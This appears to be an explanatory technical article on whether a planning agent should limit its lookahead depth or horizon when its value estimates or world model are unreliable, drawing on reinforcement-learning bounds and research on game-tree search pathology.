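# Should an AI agent limit its planning depth when its value estimates are unreliable?

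## What planning depth is and how a value estimate can be wrong

Planning depth is the number of future steps an agent simulates before it scores the situation it has reached. A chess program with a planning depth of two considers each of its own moves and each possible reply, then judges the resulting positions without playing them out. Schmid (2021) recounts in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that Alan Turing's 1950 chess algorithm looked two moves ahead, and that Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could search up to 330 million positions a second. Even Deep Blue could not search from the opening to the end of the game, so its designers built a way to judge unfinished positions using about 8,000 features of the chessboard.

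Judgements of that kind are sometimes wrong. Whether an agent should plan less far ahead when it has reason to distrust them depends on which part of the plan is unreliable.

### How a planning agent works

The agent is always in a *state*, such as a position on a chessboard or a robot's location in a room. It picks an *action*, receives a *reward* (a number that measures how good the immediate result is) and moves to a new state. Its task is to collect a large total reward over time, which can mean accepting a small reward now to get a larger one later.

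The agent needs a *world model* to plan. The textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* defines a model as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. The rules of chess provide an exact model, but a robot usually has to learn an approximate one from experience.

The agent uses the model to build a tree. From the current state it predicts the result of each available action, then the result of each action that could follow, and so on until it stops. The states where it stops are the tree's leaves. If a leaf is the end of the task, the agent can add up the rewards on the way there. Otherwise an *evaluator* has to estimate what the leaf is worth. Deep Blue's evaluator was a hand-written formula, while most recent systems use a trained neural network.

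The agent then calculates values from the leaves back to the root, a procedure that *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls rollback. It assigns each of its own decision points the highest value among the branches, and each chance event the average value, weighted by probability. It then performs the first action with the highest value. Many agents discard the rest of the plan after that, observe what happened and build a new tree. Control engineers call this model predictive control, as *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) explains.

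Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues (2022), in *Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead*, write the whole calculation in one line. The value of taking action a in state s, looking h steps ahead, is

Q(s, a) = max E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁ + γʰV(sₕ) ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ (gamma) is the discount factor, E is the average over chance events, and "max" means the agent picks its later actions as well as it can. V(sₕ) is the value of the state it reaches after h steps, which in practice is the evaluator's estimate.

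### Depth, horizon and breadth

In this formula, h is the planning depth and γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for each step of delay. A reward of 10 that arrives after twenty steps counts for about 1.2 now if γ = 0.9, and about 8.2 if γ = 0.99.

The *planning horizon* is how far into the future an agent counts consequences when it plans. A designer can set it with a cut-off or through the discount factor, γ. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) gives the usual conversion from γ to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is ten steps for γ = 0.9 and a hundred for γ = 0.99. The paper also distinguishes the planning horizon from the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem and determines how people will measure the agent's performance. The planning horizon can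 be shorter than the evaluation horizon.

Depth and horizon can easily differ. A chess program that looks one move ahead and scores each resulting position by its estimated chance of winning has a depth of one, but its horizon runs to the end of the game. Reducing the depth still counts later outcomes through the value estimate, whereas reducing the horizon excludes them. Advice to "plan less far" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of the two to reduce.

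*Search breadth* is the number of alternative actions or plans that the agent compares at a given step. A full tree with four actions at every step has 16 leaves at depth two and 1,024 at depth five, so an agent with limited computing time has to trade breadth against depth. *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning* (2021) examines that trade for an agent that can sample only a limited number of points in a large tree. Depth did better than breadth in most of the settings it covers, because a longer path can accumulate more reward and the agent can therefore learn more by sampling it. That result is about limited computation, and it does not settle what to do when the value estimates are wrong.

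The useful depth also varies between states. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, which gains very little from looking a few steps ahead while it is far from an object but needs careful planning once the object is within reach.

### A small tree

Suppose an agent must choose between two first actions, A and B. There are no rewards along the way and the discount factor is 1, so only the value of the final situation matters. Action A is familiar. Its true value is 6, and the evaluator's estimate is also 6 at every planning depth.

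Action B leads to a point where the agent can choose among four situations. Each is truly worth 4, so B is too. The evaluator correctly scores the point just after B at 4, but it scores the four later situations at 3, 4, 5 and 8.

At depth one the agent compares 6 with 4 and correctly picks A. At depth two it replaces the 4 with the highest of the four later scores, compares 6 with 8, and picks B. It ends up with 4, so looking further has lost it 2. The loss comes from taking the highest score. The four scores average only 5, so if chance had picked among the four situations with equal probability, rollback would have used that average and the agent would still have picked A.

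Now keep every estimate as it is and change the facts, so that the four situations really are worth 3, 4, 5 and 8.

| Situation after B | Estimate | True value, first case | True value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fourth | 8 | 4 | 8 |

In the second case, B really is worth 8, because the agent will be free to take the fourth situation. An agent that stops at depth one still picks A and gives up 2, which it could have gained by looking one step further.

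The agent's own numbers are identical in the two cases, so it needs outside evidence to tell which case it is in, such as a record of how often the evaluator has been wrong about situations like the fourth. If the 8 is correct with probability p and the first case holds otherwise, the extra step gains 2 with probability p and loses 2 with probability 1 − p. It improves the result on average only when p is above one half.

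A *search pathology* occurs when deeper search makes the chosen action worse on average, so one bad choice like the first case is not yet one. Schmid writes that in games, a single step of lookahead is enough to play perfectly if the values are exact. With approximate values, according to Schmid, larger trees tend to give better play in practice, but no theorem guarantees it.

### Four kinds of unreliability

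The misleading 8 could have several causes, and they behave differently as the tree grows.

The simplest kind of error is random noise in the evaluator. Suppose the errors are equally large everywhere and as often too low as too high. Each estimate is then unbiased on its own, but the highest of several tends to exceed the true value, because choosing the highest favours estimates with upward errors. This is called the optimizer's curse. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares it to choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the chosen team will still play worse than you would expect if you assumed the trend held in full. The overestimate grows with the number of options the agent compares. If all the options are truly equal and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of four estimates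 is too high by about 1.03 on average, and the best of sixteen by about 1.77. An agent can face sixteen options by planning two steps ahead with four actions at each step, or one step ahead with sixteen actions, so adding breadth can inflate the estimate as much as adding depth.

Estimates tend to be worse in *off-distribution states*, which are states that were rare or absent in the data used to train the evaluator or world model. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, isolated this problem by giving trained Atari-playing agents an exact simulator, so that any errors in value had to come from the evaluator. In one example from Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in the air, the ball was dropping and the correct move was left. The agent chose left without search but right when it searched one step ahead. It had nearly always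 moved left in such positions during training, so it had hardly ever seen the states that follow other moves, and the evaluator overrated them.

Hallak and colleagues also checked the explanation against a broader measure, the Bellman error, which is the gap between a state's estimated value and the value implied by the next reward and the next estimate. Over 200 episodes, the error was lower for the agent's usual action than for the alternatives, by a factor of 1.5 in Breakout and 2 in the game Frostbite. Search makes these errors matter more because it generates states the agent would seldom have visited and then picks whichever scores highest.

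A faulty world model is a different problem, because the evaluator may correctly value a situation that the plan will never reach. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* lists three causes of such faults: the agent has seen too few samples of a random environment, the model has generalised badly, or the environment has changed. These errors build up along a path. If each predicted step is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a five-step prediction is entirely right about 77 per cent of the time and a twenty-step prediction about 36 per cent. *HaM-World* (2026), which tests planning with a learned model, describes a trade-off in which a longer lookahead covers more of the future but compounds prediction error. Its planner looks six steps ahead and replans from a real observation after every action, so errors in one plan don't carry over into the next.

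If a model predicts too much reward, the agent can correct it after going to collect the reward and failing to find it. An agent whose model predicts too little may never discover the error. In the textbook chapter's maze example, a shorter path to the goal opened up after 3,000 steps, but two of the three agents tested never used it. Their models didn't include the shortcut, and the more they planned, the less likely they were to step towards it.

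Finally, the objective itself may omit something that matters. For example, a delivery robot's objective might count parcels and speed but leave out damage to gardens. The fourth situation in the small tree might be a route across a flower bed, which scores 8 by the stated objective but is worth 4 to the people who wrote that objective. This error can occur even when the evaluator and the model are both exact, and more data would only make the robot more confident in its route.

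Demski and Garrabrant discuss this under Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises for it. They classify the failures differently. In one of their categories, optimisation pushes the agent out of the range where the measure and the goal agree. This category includes both some off-distribution errors and some omissions in the objective. They add that the measure may show no sign of breaking down while optimisation is weak, which can make the problem hard to detect early.

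These differences make a single rule about depth unlikely to suit every case. In the earlier formula, the evaluator's estimate has a weight of γʰ, which for γ = 0.9 is 0.59 at five steps and 0.12 at twenty. With an exact simulator, looking further therefore makes the agent rely less on a noisy evaluator, although it also adds leaves from which the agent may pick an overrated one. With a faulty model, the same extra steps put more weight on the model's faulty predictions. If the errors come from off-distribution states, the effect of depth depends largely on which branches lead to those states, and a uniform limit would cut off familiar branches too. An omitted concern, such as damage to a flower bed, has no fixed relation to depth, because a robot can ruin the bed in one step and a fifty-step plan may never go near it.

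### What an agent could do about it

An agent with reason to doubt the 8 can search less deeply, stopping after one step and taking A. It can also keep its depth but compare fewer follow-up situations, which makes it less likely that one of them is badly overrated. Or it can correct the estimate by moving the 8 towards the values that such situations usually turn out to have.

Choosing cautiously, or *pessimism*, means ranking options by a low estimate of their value, with a larger deduction where data are scarce. Deducting 3 for an unfamiliar situation would lower the 8 to 5, so that A ranks first again. *Quantilization* means sampling at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, so that one inflated score does not determine the choice.

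The agent can also gather information before it commits. In the maze with the new shortcut, only one agent found it. That agent tracked how long ago it had last tried each action in each place, and added a bonus to the actions it had gone longest without trying.

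## What the theorems on planning horizons say

For an agent with an exact world model, the standard theorem supports planning further ahead when value estimates are unreliable. Every plan that stops early ends in a state the evaluator may misjudge. Looking further ahead reduces the agent's maximum possible loss, and the reduction is largest when the evaluator is poor.

### An exact model and an unreliable evaluator

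Suppose the evaluator is never wrong by more than ε in any state, in either direction. The agent looks h steps ahead and replans after every action. Compared with an agent that always acts optimally, it loses at most

2γʰε / (1 − γ)

in total discounted reward, whatever state it starts in. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 18 at a planning depth of one, 11.8 at five and 7.0 at ten.

The proof starts from the bound for one-step lookahead. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on control with learned models, gives this bound as 2γξ/(1 − γ) for value estimates that are wrong by at most ξ. The factor of 2 is there because the agent may overrate a bad action and underrate a good one at the same time. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for a similar mistake at every later step.

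Suppose the agent replaces each state's estimate with the best available sum of the next reward and the discounted estimate that follows it. The reward is exact, so only the discounted estimate carries an error, and the largest error shrinks to at most γ times its old size. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that h-step lookahead is equivalent to repeating this replacement h − 1 times and then looking one step ahead. After those replacements, ξ is at most γʰ⁻¹ε, and substituting this into the one-step bound gives the formula. Efroni and colleagues credit the h-step policy to work by Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis in 1995.

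A similar result holds for tasks that end after H steps. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) considers an agent that computes its values backwards in blocks of h steps, with an error of up to ε in each block. The agent's loss is at most (2H/h)ε. This bound shrinks as the lookahead depth h grows, because there are fewer blocks and so fewer errors to add up. In a twenty-step task with ε = 1, the bound falls from 40 at depth one to 4 at depth ten.

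Control engineers often study linear systems with quadratic costs, where the aim is to hold something near a target without using too much effort. For these systems, *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that any non-negative quadratic estimate of future cost, however rough, yields a stable controller once the lookahead exceeds some threshold. If the lookahead is too short, a bad enough estimate can leave the system unstable.

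Depth can also help while the evaluator is still being trained. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) finds that deeper lookahead lets an agent learn from fewer samples but requires more computation. The benefit depends heavily on how the agent updates its evaluator. Efroni and colleagues proved that one natural method, which plans h steps deep but builds each update from m rewards and an old estimate, can multiply the largest error by γᵐ + γʰ. With γ = 0.9 and m = 1, this factor is 1.71 at depth two and stays above 1 until depth 22. They fix this by reusing the values the search has already computed for the states just below the root, which reduces the factor to γʰ.

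All these results measure loss in the agent's stated rewards, so they have no bearing on an objective that omits something.

### Why a smaller bound may not mean a better choice

The formula gives an upper bound on the loss, and the actual loss can rise while that bound falls. In the small tree of the previous section, the agent's loss rose from 0 at depth one to 2 at depth two, which is consistent with the theorem.

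The bound on the loss can also be too high to be useful. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so a bound of 18 or 11.8 rules nothing out. In this example, the bound drops below 10 only at depth seven.

Another reason is that ε is the largest error in any state, including states the agent would never normally visit. An agent that acts directly on its trained preferences may do well because it stays where its evaluator is accurate, but the bound doesn't account for this. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) does prove that lookahead improves on the agent's current policy (its rule for choosing an action in each state), but it assumes that the evaluator holds the exact value of that policy. In that case, the h-step plan is at least as good from every state and strictly better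 from some, unless the policy was already optimal. The guarantee doesn't hold with an approximate evaluator, and when Hallak and colleagues gave trained Atari agents an exact simulator, search often lowered their scores.

### When the model is wrong as well

A simple calculation shows how a faulty model changes the answer. Let mₖ be the largest error in value that the model introduces at step k. If the agent looks h steps ahead, its estimate of the best achievable value is off by at most

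m₁ + γm₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹mₕ + γʰε

Planning h steps instead of h − 1 adds a model-error term of γʰ⁻¹mₕ to the bound and cuts the evaluator's term from γʰ⁻¹ε to γʰε, for a net change of γʰ⁻¹[mₕ − (1 − γ)ε]. The extra step therefore lowers the bound only if mₕ, the model's error at that step, is below (1 − γ)ε.

If γ = 0.95 and ε = 10, the threshold is 0.5. If the model's error is 0.1 at the first step and grows by 0.1 with each further step, it reaches the threshold at the fifth step.

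| Planning depth | Largest possible error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 9.60 |
| 3 | 9.13 |
| 5 | 9.05 |
| 7 | 9.27 |
| 10 | 10.06 |

Depths four and five tie for the minimum, which is less than 10 per cent better than no lookahead, and by ten steps the agent would do better with the evaluator alone. The threshold also depends heavily on the discount factor. If γ were 0.99, the threshold would be 0.1, and even one step of lookahead would not help. The evaluator's estimate would lose only 1 per cent of its weight with each step, so lookahead with a faulty model could bring very little improvement.

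If the model error is the same at every step, the bound is lowest at either the greatest planning depth or the smallest. With an error of 0.4 per step, each extra step lowers the bound towards 8, while an error of 0.6 raises it towards 12. When the evaluator is equally reliable at every depth, an intermediate depth can be best only if model errors grow along the path.

The evaluator may get worse as the plan moves into unfamiliar states. If its largest error at depth h is εₕ, the condition becomes mₕ < εₕ₋₁ − γεₕ. Even with an exact model, an extra step stops helping once the evaluator's error grows by more than a factor of 1/γ per step. For γ = 0.95, that is growth of about 5 per cent. An agent with an exact simulator can therefore have a good reason to stop early if its evaluator is poor in unfamiliar states.

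*Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2023) proves a similar all-or-nothing result for model predictive control with an estimated linear model and an approximate value function. The planning depth is called the "prediction horizon", N. In the simplest case, the condition for a longer plan has the same form as the rule above, with γ replaced by a rate that reflects how quickly the controlled system settles down. The bound on the loss is therefore lowest at N = 1 if the model is worse than the value function, and at an unlimited N if the value function is worse.

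They checked this on 25 controllers for randomly generated systems with ten state variables. Most controllers did best either at N = 1 or at the longest lookahead, and performance levelled off soon after N = 5 in every case. A few did best at two or three steps, but only slightly better than with a long plan. If the controller has no value function and counts everything after step N as zero, their bound always improves with N, even with a faulty model.

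A controller that keeps learning can lengthen its plans as its model improves. In Shi and colleagues' analysis, a fixed depth leaves a small loss at every step, so the total loss grows in proportion to the running time. If the depth instead grows with the logarithm of time, the bound on the total loss grows only about as fast as the square root of time.

Growing errors do not guarantee a middle depth either. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound for general environments in which the model's predicted probabilities can be off by up to ε_m at each step:

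2/(1 − γʰ) × [C + ε_p/2 + γʰε]

Here ε_p is the shortfall from an imperfect search, and C is the error that comes from the model. C grows along the path because the agent chains t predictions to reach the reward after t steps, so that reward has an error of tε_m. The divisor 1 − γʰ applies to an agent that carries out all h steps before planning again.

The formula for C is

C = R_max × (sum of γᵗtε_m for t from 0 to h − 1) + γʰhε_mV_max

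where R_max is the largest reward and V_max the largest value the evaluator can return. If V_max is as high as the rewards could possibly justify, R_max/(1 − γ), the terms in h cancel. The model's contribution to the whole bound is then 2γε_mR_max/(1 − γ)² at every depth. An agent that looks one step ahead also relies on the model each time it acts, and in the worst case its mistakes cost just as much. Since the evaluator's contribution still falls with h, this bound is best for the deepest plan, however bad the model. Only if the evaluator's values have a smaller maximum does the model's contribution rise with depth and a middle depth become possible.

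How fast errors grow in practice depends partly on how the designer trained the model. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) describes a shooting game in which the agent fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that moves from side to side. The model predicts the next image from the current one alone, so it cannot determine which way a bullseye is moving, but it can predict everything else perfectly. When the model predicts from its own slightly wrong image, that image is unlike any in its training data, so the model makes further errors. After a few steps it predicts that the targets will probably vanish, and the plan is useless.

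A different model in the same example makes identical mistakes on real images but still predicts sensibly from a faulty one, and its predictions stay useful for much longer. Both models have the same one-step accuracy, so a designer who measures only that could easily choose the wrong planning depth. Talvitie recommends training the model on its own faulty outputs, with the real next state as the correct answer, and proves a tighter bound for this method when the environment is deterministic. The method can mislead in random environments, where the model may rightly predict tails while the real coin lands on heads.

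### Shorter horizons as protection against overfitting

The results so far concern depth, while Jiang and colleagues study the planning horizon, which they control through the discount factor. Their agent's model is wrong because the agent has too little data. The agent tries each action in each state n times, estimates the transition probabilities from the outcomes, and computes the best policy as if the estimates were exact. Its planning discount factor, γ, may be lower than the true one, γ_eval.

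They treat the choice of policy as a problem of overfitting, in which a learner with too many options picks one that fits the noise in its sample. Their first theorem counts the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. When γ = 0, only immediate rewards matter, so the count is one, provided no state has a tie for the best reward. The count never falls as γ rises, because a policy that is optimal at a low γ is also optimal at a higher γ if the transition probabilities are changed so that each state sometimes repeats. For γ close enough to 1, the count is at least |A|^(|S|−2), where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

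Their second theorem bounds the loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than

R_max(γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] + [2R_max/(1 − γ)²] × √[ log(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n ]

where |Π| is the number of policies from the first theorem. The part before the plus sign is the cost of short-sightedness, which disappears when γ = γ_eval. The rest is the cost of the estimated model. It rises with γ, both through |Π| and through the division by (1 − γ)², and shrinks as n grows. The best γ therefore tends to lie somewhere in between, and moves up as the agent collects more data. A lower discount factor acts a little like pessimism, since it deducts most from distant rewards, but it deducts the same from certain and doubtful ones.

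The theorem is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, because the bound's values are far too large to use directly. For ten states, two actions, γ = γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the loss from planning with an estimated model exceeds the largest possible total reward until the agent has tried each action in each state about 250,000 times.

The experiments are more informative than the theorems about how much to shorten the planning horizon. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to five of the ten states. The true discount factor was 0.99. For each environment they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of ten random actions, and tried planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99. As the theory predicts, the average loss fell and then rose as the planning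 discount factor increased. The best planning discount factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and was higher with more data. By the usual conversion, a discount factor of 0.65 corresponds to a horizon of about three steps, compared with a hundred for the true discount factor.

That reduction is very large, and these environments probably exaggerate it. When an action can lead to half of all states in one step, the effects of a choice fade quickly, so planning further ahead adds little. But if the only reward were far away in a maze, an agent with a three-step horizon would have no reason to head towards it.

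They also tested planning depth directly, in a simulated task where a robot collects rock samples. The agent had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of simulated futures, so its errors came from sampling. A middle depth earned the most reward with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulations, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations, much as it did with the amount of data.

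An agent can choose its planning horizon without knowing the true model. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, used two of them to plan with each candidate discount factor, and scored each resulting policy on a model built from the third. Averaged over 10,000 random environments, choosing the discount factor this way performed close to the best fixed one at every sample size, while each fixed value did badly at some sample sizes. The method can overrate short-sighted policies, because a model built from a small held-out sample looks less random than the real environment.

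### How the structure of the problem changes the best horizon

The bound of Jiang and colleagues does not account for how the environment's states connect to each other. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) accounts for this with two quantities. The first, κ, is the gap in value between the best and worst states. The second, δ, now stands for how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. If either is zero, the agent loses nothing by looking only at immediate rewards. For example, δ is zero for a shop whose recommendations today have no effect on tomorrow's customers.

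They also use the *Blackwell discount factor*, the value above which a longer horizon no longer changes the optimal policy. Writing g for it, they show that the loss is at most

κ(g − γ)/(1 − g) × [D(δ₁) + D(δ₂)] + ε̂(1 − γ)/(1 − g)

where D(x) = (x/2) / [1 − g(1 − x/2)]. Here δ₁ measures how much the next state depends on following the short-horizon policy instead of the long-horizon one, and δ₂ does the same for policies computed from the estimated and the true model. The loss that the estimated model causes at the planning discount itself is ε̂.

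Raising γ to g removes everything but ε̂. Raising it further has no benefit and makes the agent more vulnerable to errors in its model. The new bound is tighter than the earlier one if ε̂ is small enough, which was true in at least 80 per cent of the random environments Lefebvre and Durand sampled. But an agent would need the true model to calculate either bound, so the bounds are mainly useful as a guide to which problems suit a short horizon.

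Problems with partial observability, where the agent cannot see the full state, seem to be among them. Lefebvre and Durand took 10,000 random environments with ten states each and merged the states into fewer and fewer groups, with the agent unable to tell apart states in the same group. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the groups became coarser. When all ten states looked alike, looking beyond the immediate reward had no benefit, because the agent could not adapt its later actions to the state it had reached.

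They then trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise. With clean sensors, the largest discount factor, 0.98, earned the most reward. With moderate noise, some of the smaller ones did better, and with heavy noise, none of the agents learned the task. The agents learned a policy directly without building a tree, so the result is about the planning horizon, not depth. It also comes from one simple task, with ten trained agents for each setting.

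## Games in which looking further ahead leads to worse moves

The bounds in the previous section shrink with depth because discounting reduces the evaluator's weight at every step. Board games usually have no discounting (γ = 1) because only the final result counts, so the evaluator's estimate keeps its full weight at any depth. The agent knows the rules, so its model is exact and the errors come from the evaluator. In some such games, looking further ahead makes an agent choose worse moves on average.

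### Minimax search and Nau's theorem

Programs for games such as chess have traditionally chosen their moves by *minimax* search, which is rollback with an opponent added. The program takes the highest score where it is to move and the lowest where its opponent is, because the opponent will pick whatever is worst for the program. If every branch reaches the end of the game, the program finds a perfect move. Otherwise, it treats the evaluator's scores as exact.

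Deeper minimax search had made chess and draughts programs stronger, and around 1980 Dana Nau and D. F. Beal independently tried to explain why. Their mathematical models instead predicted that searching deeper would make play worse. According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, Beal had hoped to show that working values back up the tree reduces error, and he called the result "disappointing".

Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) considers games without draws, so one side can force a win from any position. Whenever the choice of move matters, the player has m winning moves and n losing ones. The paper assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent and equally likely at every depth. Nau proved that for almost every evaluator of this kind, and for all but a finite number of values of m and n, as the search gets deeper, the chance of choosing a winning move tends to m/(m + n), the same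 as if the player picked at random.

In these games, looking further ahead leads to worse moves because a deeper search is more likely to give every move the same score, so the program must choose at random. The theorem applies only when the search stops before the end of the game.

### How errors pass up a tree

A small example shows the scores converging. Suppose each player always has two moves. In a won position, only one of them keeps the win, and in a lost position, both lose. The evaluator labels each position as won or lost for the player to move, and each label has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

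Let e_won be the chance that the program mislabels a won position and e_lost the chance that it mislabels a lost one. Searching one step further changes them to

new e_won = e_lost × (1 − e_won)

new e_lost = 1 − (1 − e_won)²

The first formula holds because a won position has one move that leaves the opponent lost and one that leaves the opponent winning. The program mislabels the position as lost only if it mislabels the first result and labels the second correctly. In a lost position, both moves leave the opponent winning, so the program mislabels the position as won if it mislabels either result.

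In a won position, the program chooses between two moves, one that leaves the opponent losing and one that leaves the opponent winning. If it gives both resulting positions the same label, it picks one at random. Its probability of choosing correctly is 1 − (e_won + e_lost)/2, where e_won and e_lost are the error rates for the two positions it is comparing.

| Planning depth | e_won | e_lost | Chance of the right move |
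|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 86% |
| 4 | 14% | 32% | 77% |
| 6 | 19% | 47% | 67% |
| 8 | 22% | 61% | 59% |
| 10 | 20% | 73% | 53% |

The two positions get the same label 18 per cent of the time at depth one and 64 per cent at depth ten. The chance of choosing the right move approaches one half as depth increases, as Nau's theorem predicts for m = n = 1.

Wilson, Parker and Nau (2009), in *Error Minimizing Minimax*, calculate how searching one move deeper changes the error rate in a position with two possible moves. If both moves win, the program misses the win only if it mislabels both results, so an error rate of e falls to e², or from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. If only one move wins, the error rate falls to e(1 − e), or 9 per cent. The error rate rises only in a lost position, where both moves lose, to 1 − (1 − e)², or 19 per cent. Any game that both players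 can win contains lost positions, so Wilson and colleagues expect every interesting game to have parts where a deeper search does harm.

A lost position doesn't always cause trouble, however. If the opponent has two winning replies to each move instead of one, looking two steps ahead cuts the error to about 2 per cent. The larger errors in the table come from a game in which every win depends on finding a single move.

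### Which games are affected

Nau's first trees were purely mathematical, but in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) found the same effect in a game that people could play. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study the efficiency of search. It starts with a board of randomly placed 1s and 0s. One player cuts the board vertically and keeps half, then the other cuts that half horizontally and keeps half. They take turns until one square is left, which decides the winner. The obvious evaluator counts the 1s on the remaining board. It becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, yet the longer the game, the more often a deeper search led to a worse move.

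Searching deeper is more likely to lead to worse moves in games with a high branching factor, meaning many available moves in each position. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, proved that with enough moves per position, a deep enough search will almost certainly give every move the same top score if the evaluator's errors are mostly independent. Nau also simulated 3,200 of Pearl's games for each of several settings. In six-turn games with two moves available per turn, the share of correct decisions rose from 81 per cent at depth one to 83 per cent at depth four. With six moves available, it fell from 62 to 57 per cent.

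Looking further ahead no longer led to worse moves when Nau made neighbouring positions similar. In this version, each square's value depends on a sum of random steps down the tree, and neighbouring squares share most of those steps. With six options per turn, the share of correct decisions rose from 98.5 per cent at depth one to 99.9 per cent at depth four. Similarity helps because a won position then usually offers several winning moves, and the program misses the win only if it misjudges all of them.

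Early endings also help prevent pathology. Pearl showed that in one class of games, the evaluator's error must fall by more than half with each extra step to avoid pathology, but that the problem disappears if some lines of play end early at random. The search then reaches some positions whose exact values are known. Bruce Abramson tested a related idea in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* by running one program with each of two evaluators. Deeper search made the program worse when its evaluator recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it recognised them at various levels.

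The third main condition is an evaluator with few distinct values. In *Why Minimax Works* (2005), Luštrek, Gams and Bratko rebuilt Beal's model with real numbers in place of wins and losses. In their version, the evaluator's error is random noise of the same size at every depth, and the pathology disappears without assuming that neighbouring positions are similar.

Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search*, a summary of a doctoral thesis, explains why looking further ahead need not lead to worse moves, even with a noisy evaluator. Each move changes a position's value by a limited amount, so positions near a balanced starting point are nearly balanced too, while positions further down can be clearly won or lost. The same amount of noise is less likely to make a clear win look like a loss than a narrow one. The evaluator therefore confuses wins and losses less often at greater depth, which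 is enough to offset the growth of errors as values are passed back up the search tree.

The best of several noisy scores also varies less than a single score. If two positions are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher score has a standard deviation of 0.83 and is too high by 0.56 on average, which is the optimizer's curse again. But if every branch has the same upward bias, the bias does not change the ranking of the moves, and the program benefits from the smaller spread.

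The pathology returns if the evaluator has only a few possible values. Each level of minimax discards extreme values, and after a few levels only two values may be left.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) studied the three factors together and then looked for the effect in real games. According to the summary in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018), between 5.5 and 9.2 per cent of positions in the chess endgames were pathological, although deeper search helped in those endgames overall. In kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits, deeper search was consistently harmful once the branching factor was high enough.

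### Planning without an opponent

The effect can occur without an opponent. In *Pathology in Single-Agent Search*, Luštrek analyses a small tree in which an agent looks for the path with the lowest total weight. The agent chooses the wrong first step 46.1 per cent of the time when it looks one step ahead and 48.6 per cent when it looks two steps ahead.

The better first step leads to one low-cost option and one high-cost option, while the worse step leads to two options of nearly equal cost. The agent judges each first step by the lower of the two cost estimates that follow it. That estimate tends to be too low, an effect called the optimizer's curse. This bias favours the worse step because it is stronger when the true costs are close and either estimate could be the lower one.

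Luštrek tested several kinds of evaluator on 100,000 random trees. The most helpful property was consistency, meaning that the estimated total cost never falls as the path gets longer. Admissibility, which means never overestimating the cost, helped only in some cases. The evidence on admissibility is mixed, because *Thinking Too Much*, a paper on path-finding, cites an experiment on the eight-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle) in which the opposite property, never underestimating the cost, prevented pathology.

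Luštrek also found that looking further ahead led to worse moves on maps from commercial computer games, where the effect was common but not very strong. This was partly because the path-finding algorithm revised its estimates as it went, which worked best at small depths. The algorithm also searched again only after moving as many steps as it had looked ahead, so an agent with a shorter lookahead replanned more often. A comparison of planning depths can therefore be misleading unless every agent replans equally often.

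### Cutting the search only where it does harm

If only some parts of a tree are pathological, limiting depth everywhere would also lose the benefits of deeper search in the other parts. Wilson and colleagues designed an algorithm, *error-minimizing minimax*, to avoid this. It searches to full depth but tracks an estimated error rate for every value it calculates. At each position, it keeps either the value from the search or the evaluator's direct estimate for that position, whichever has the lower estimated error.

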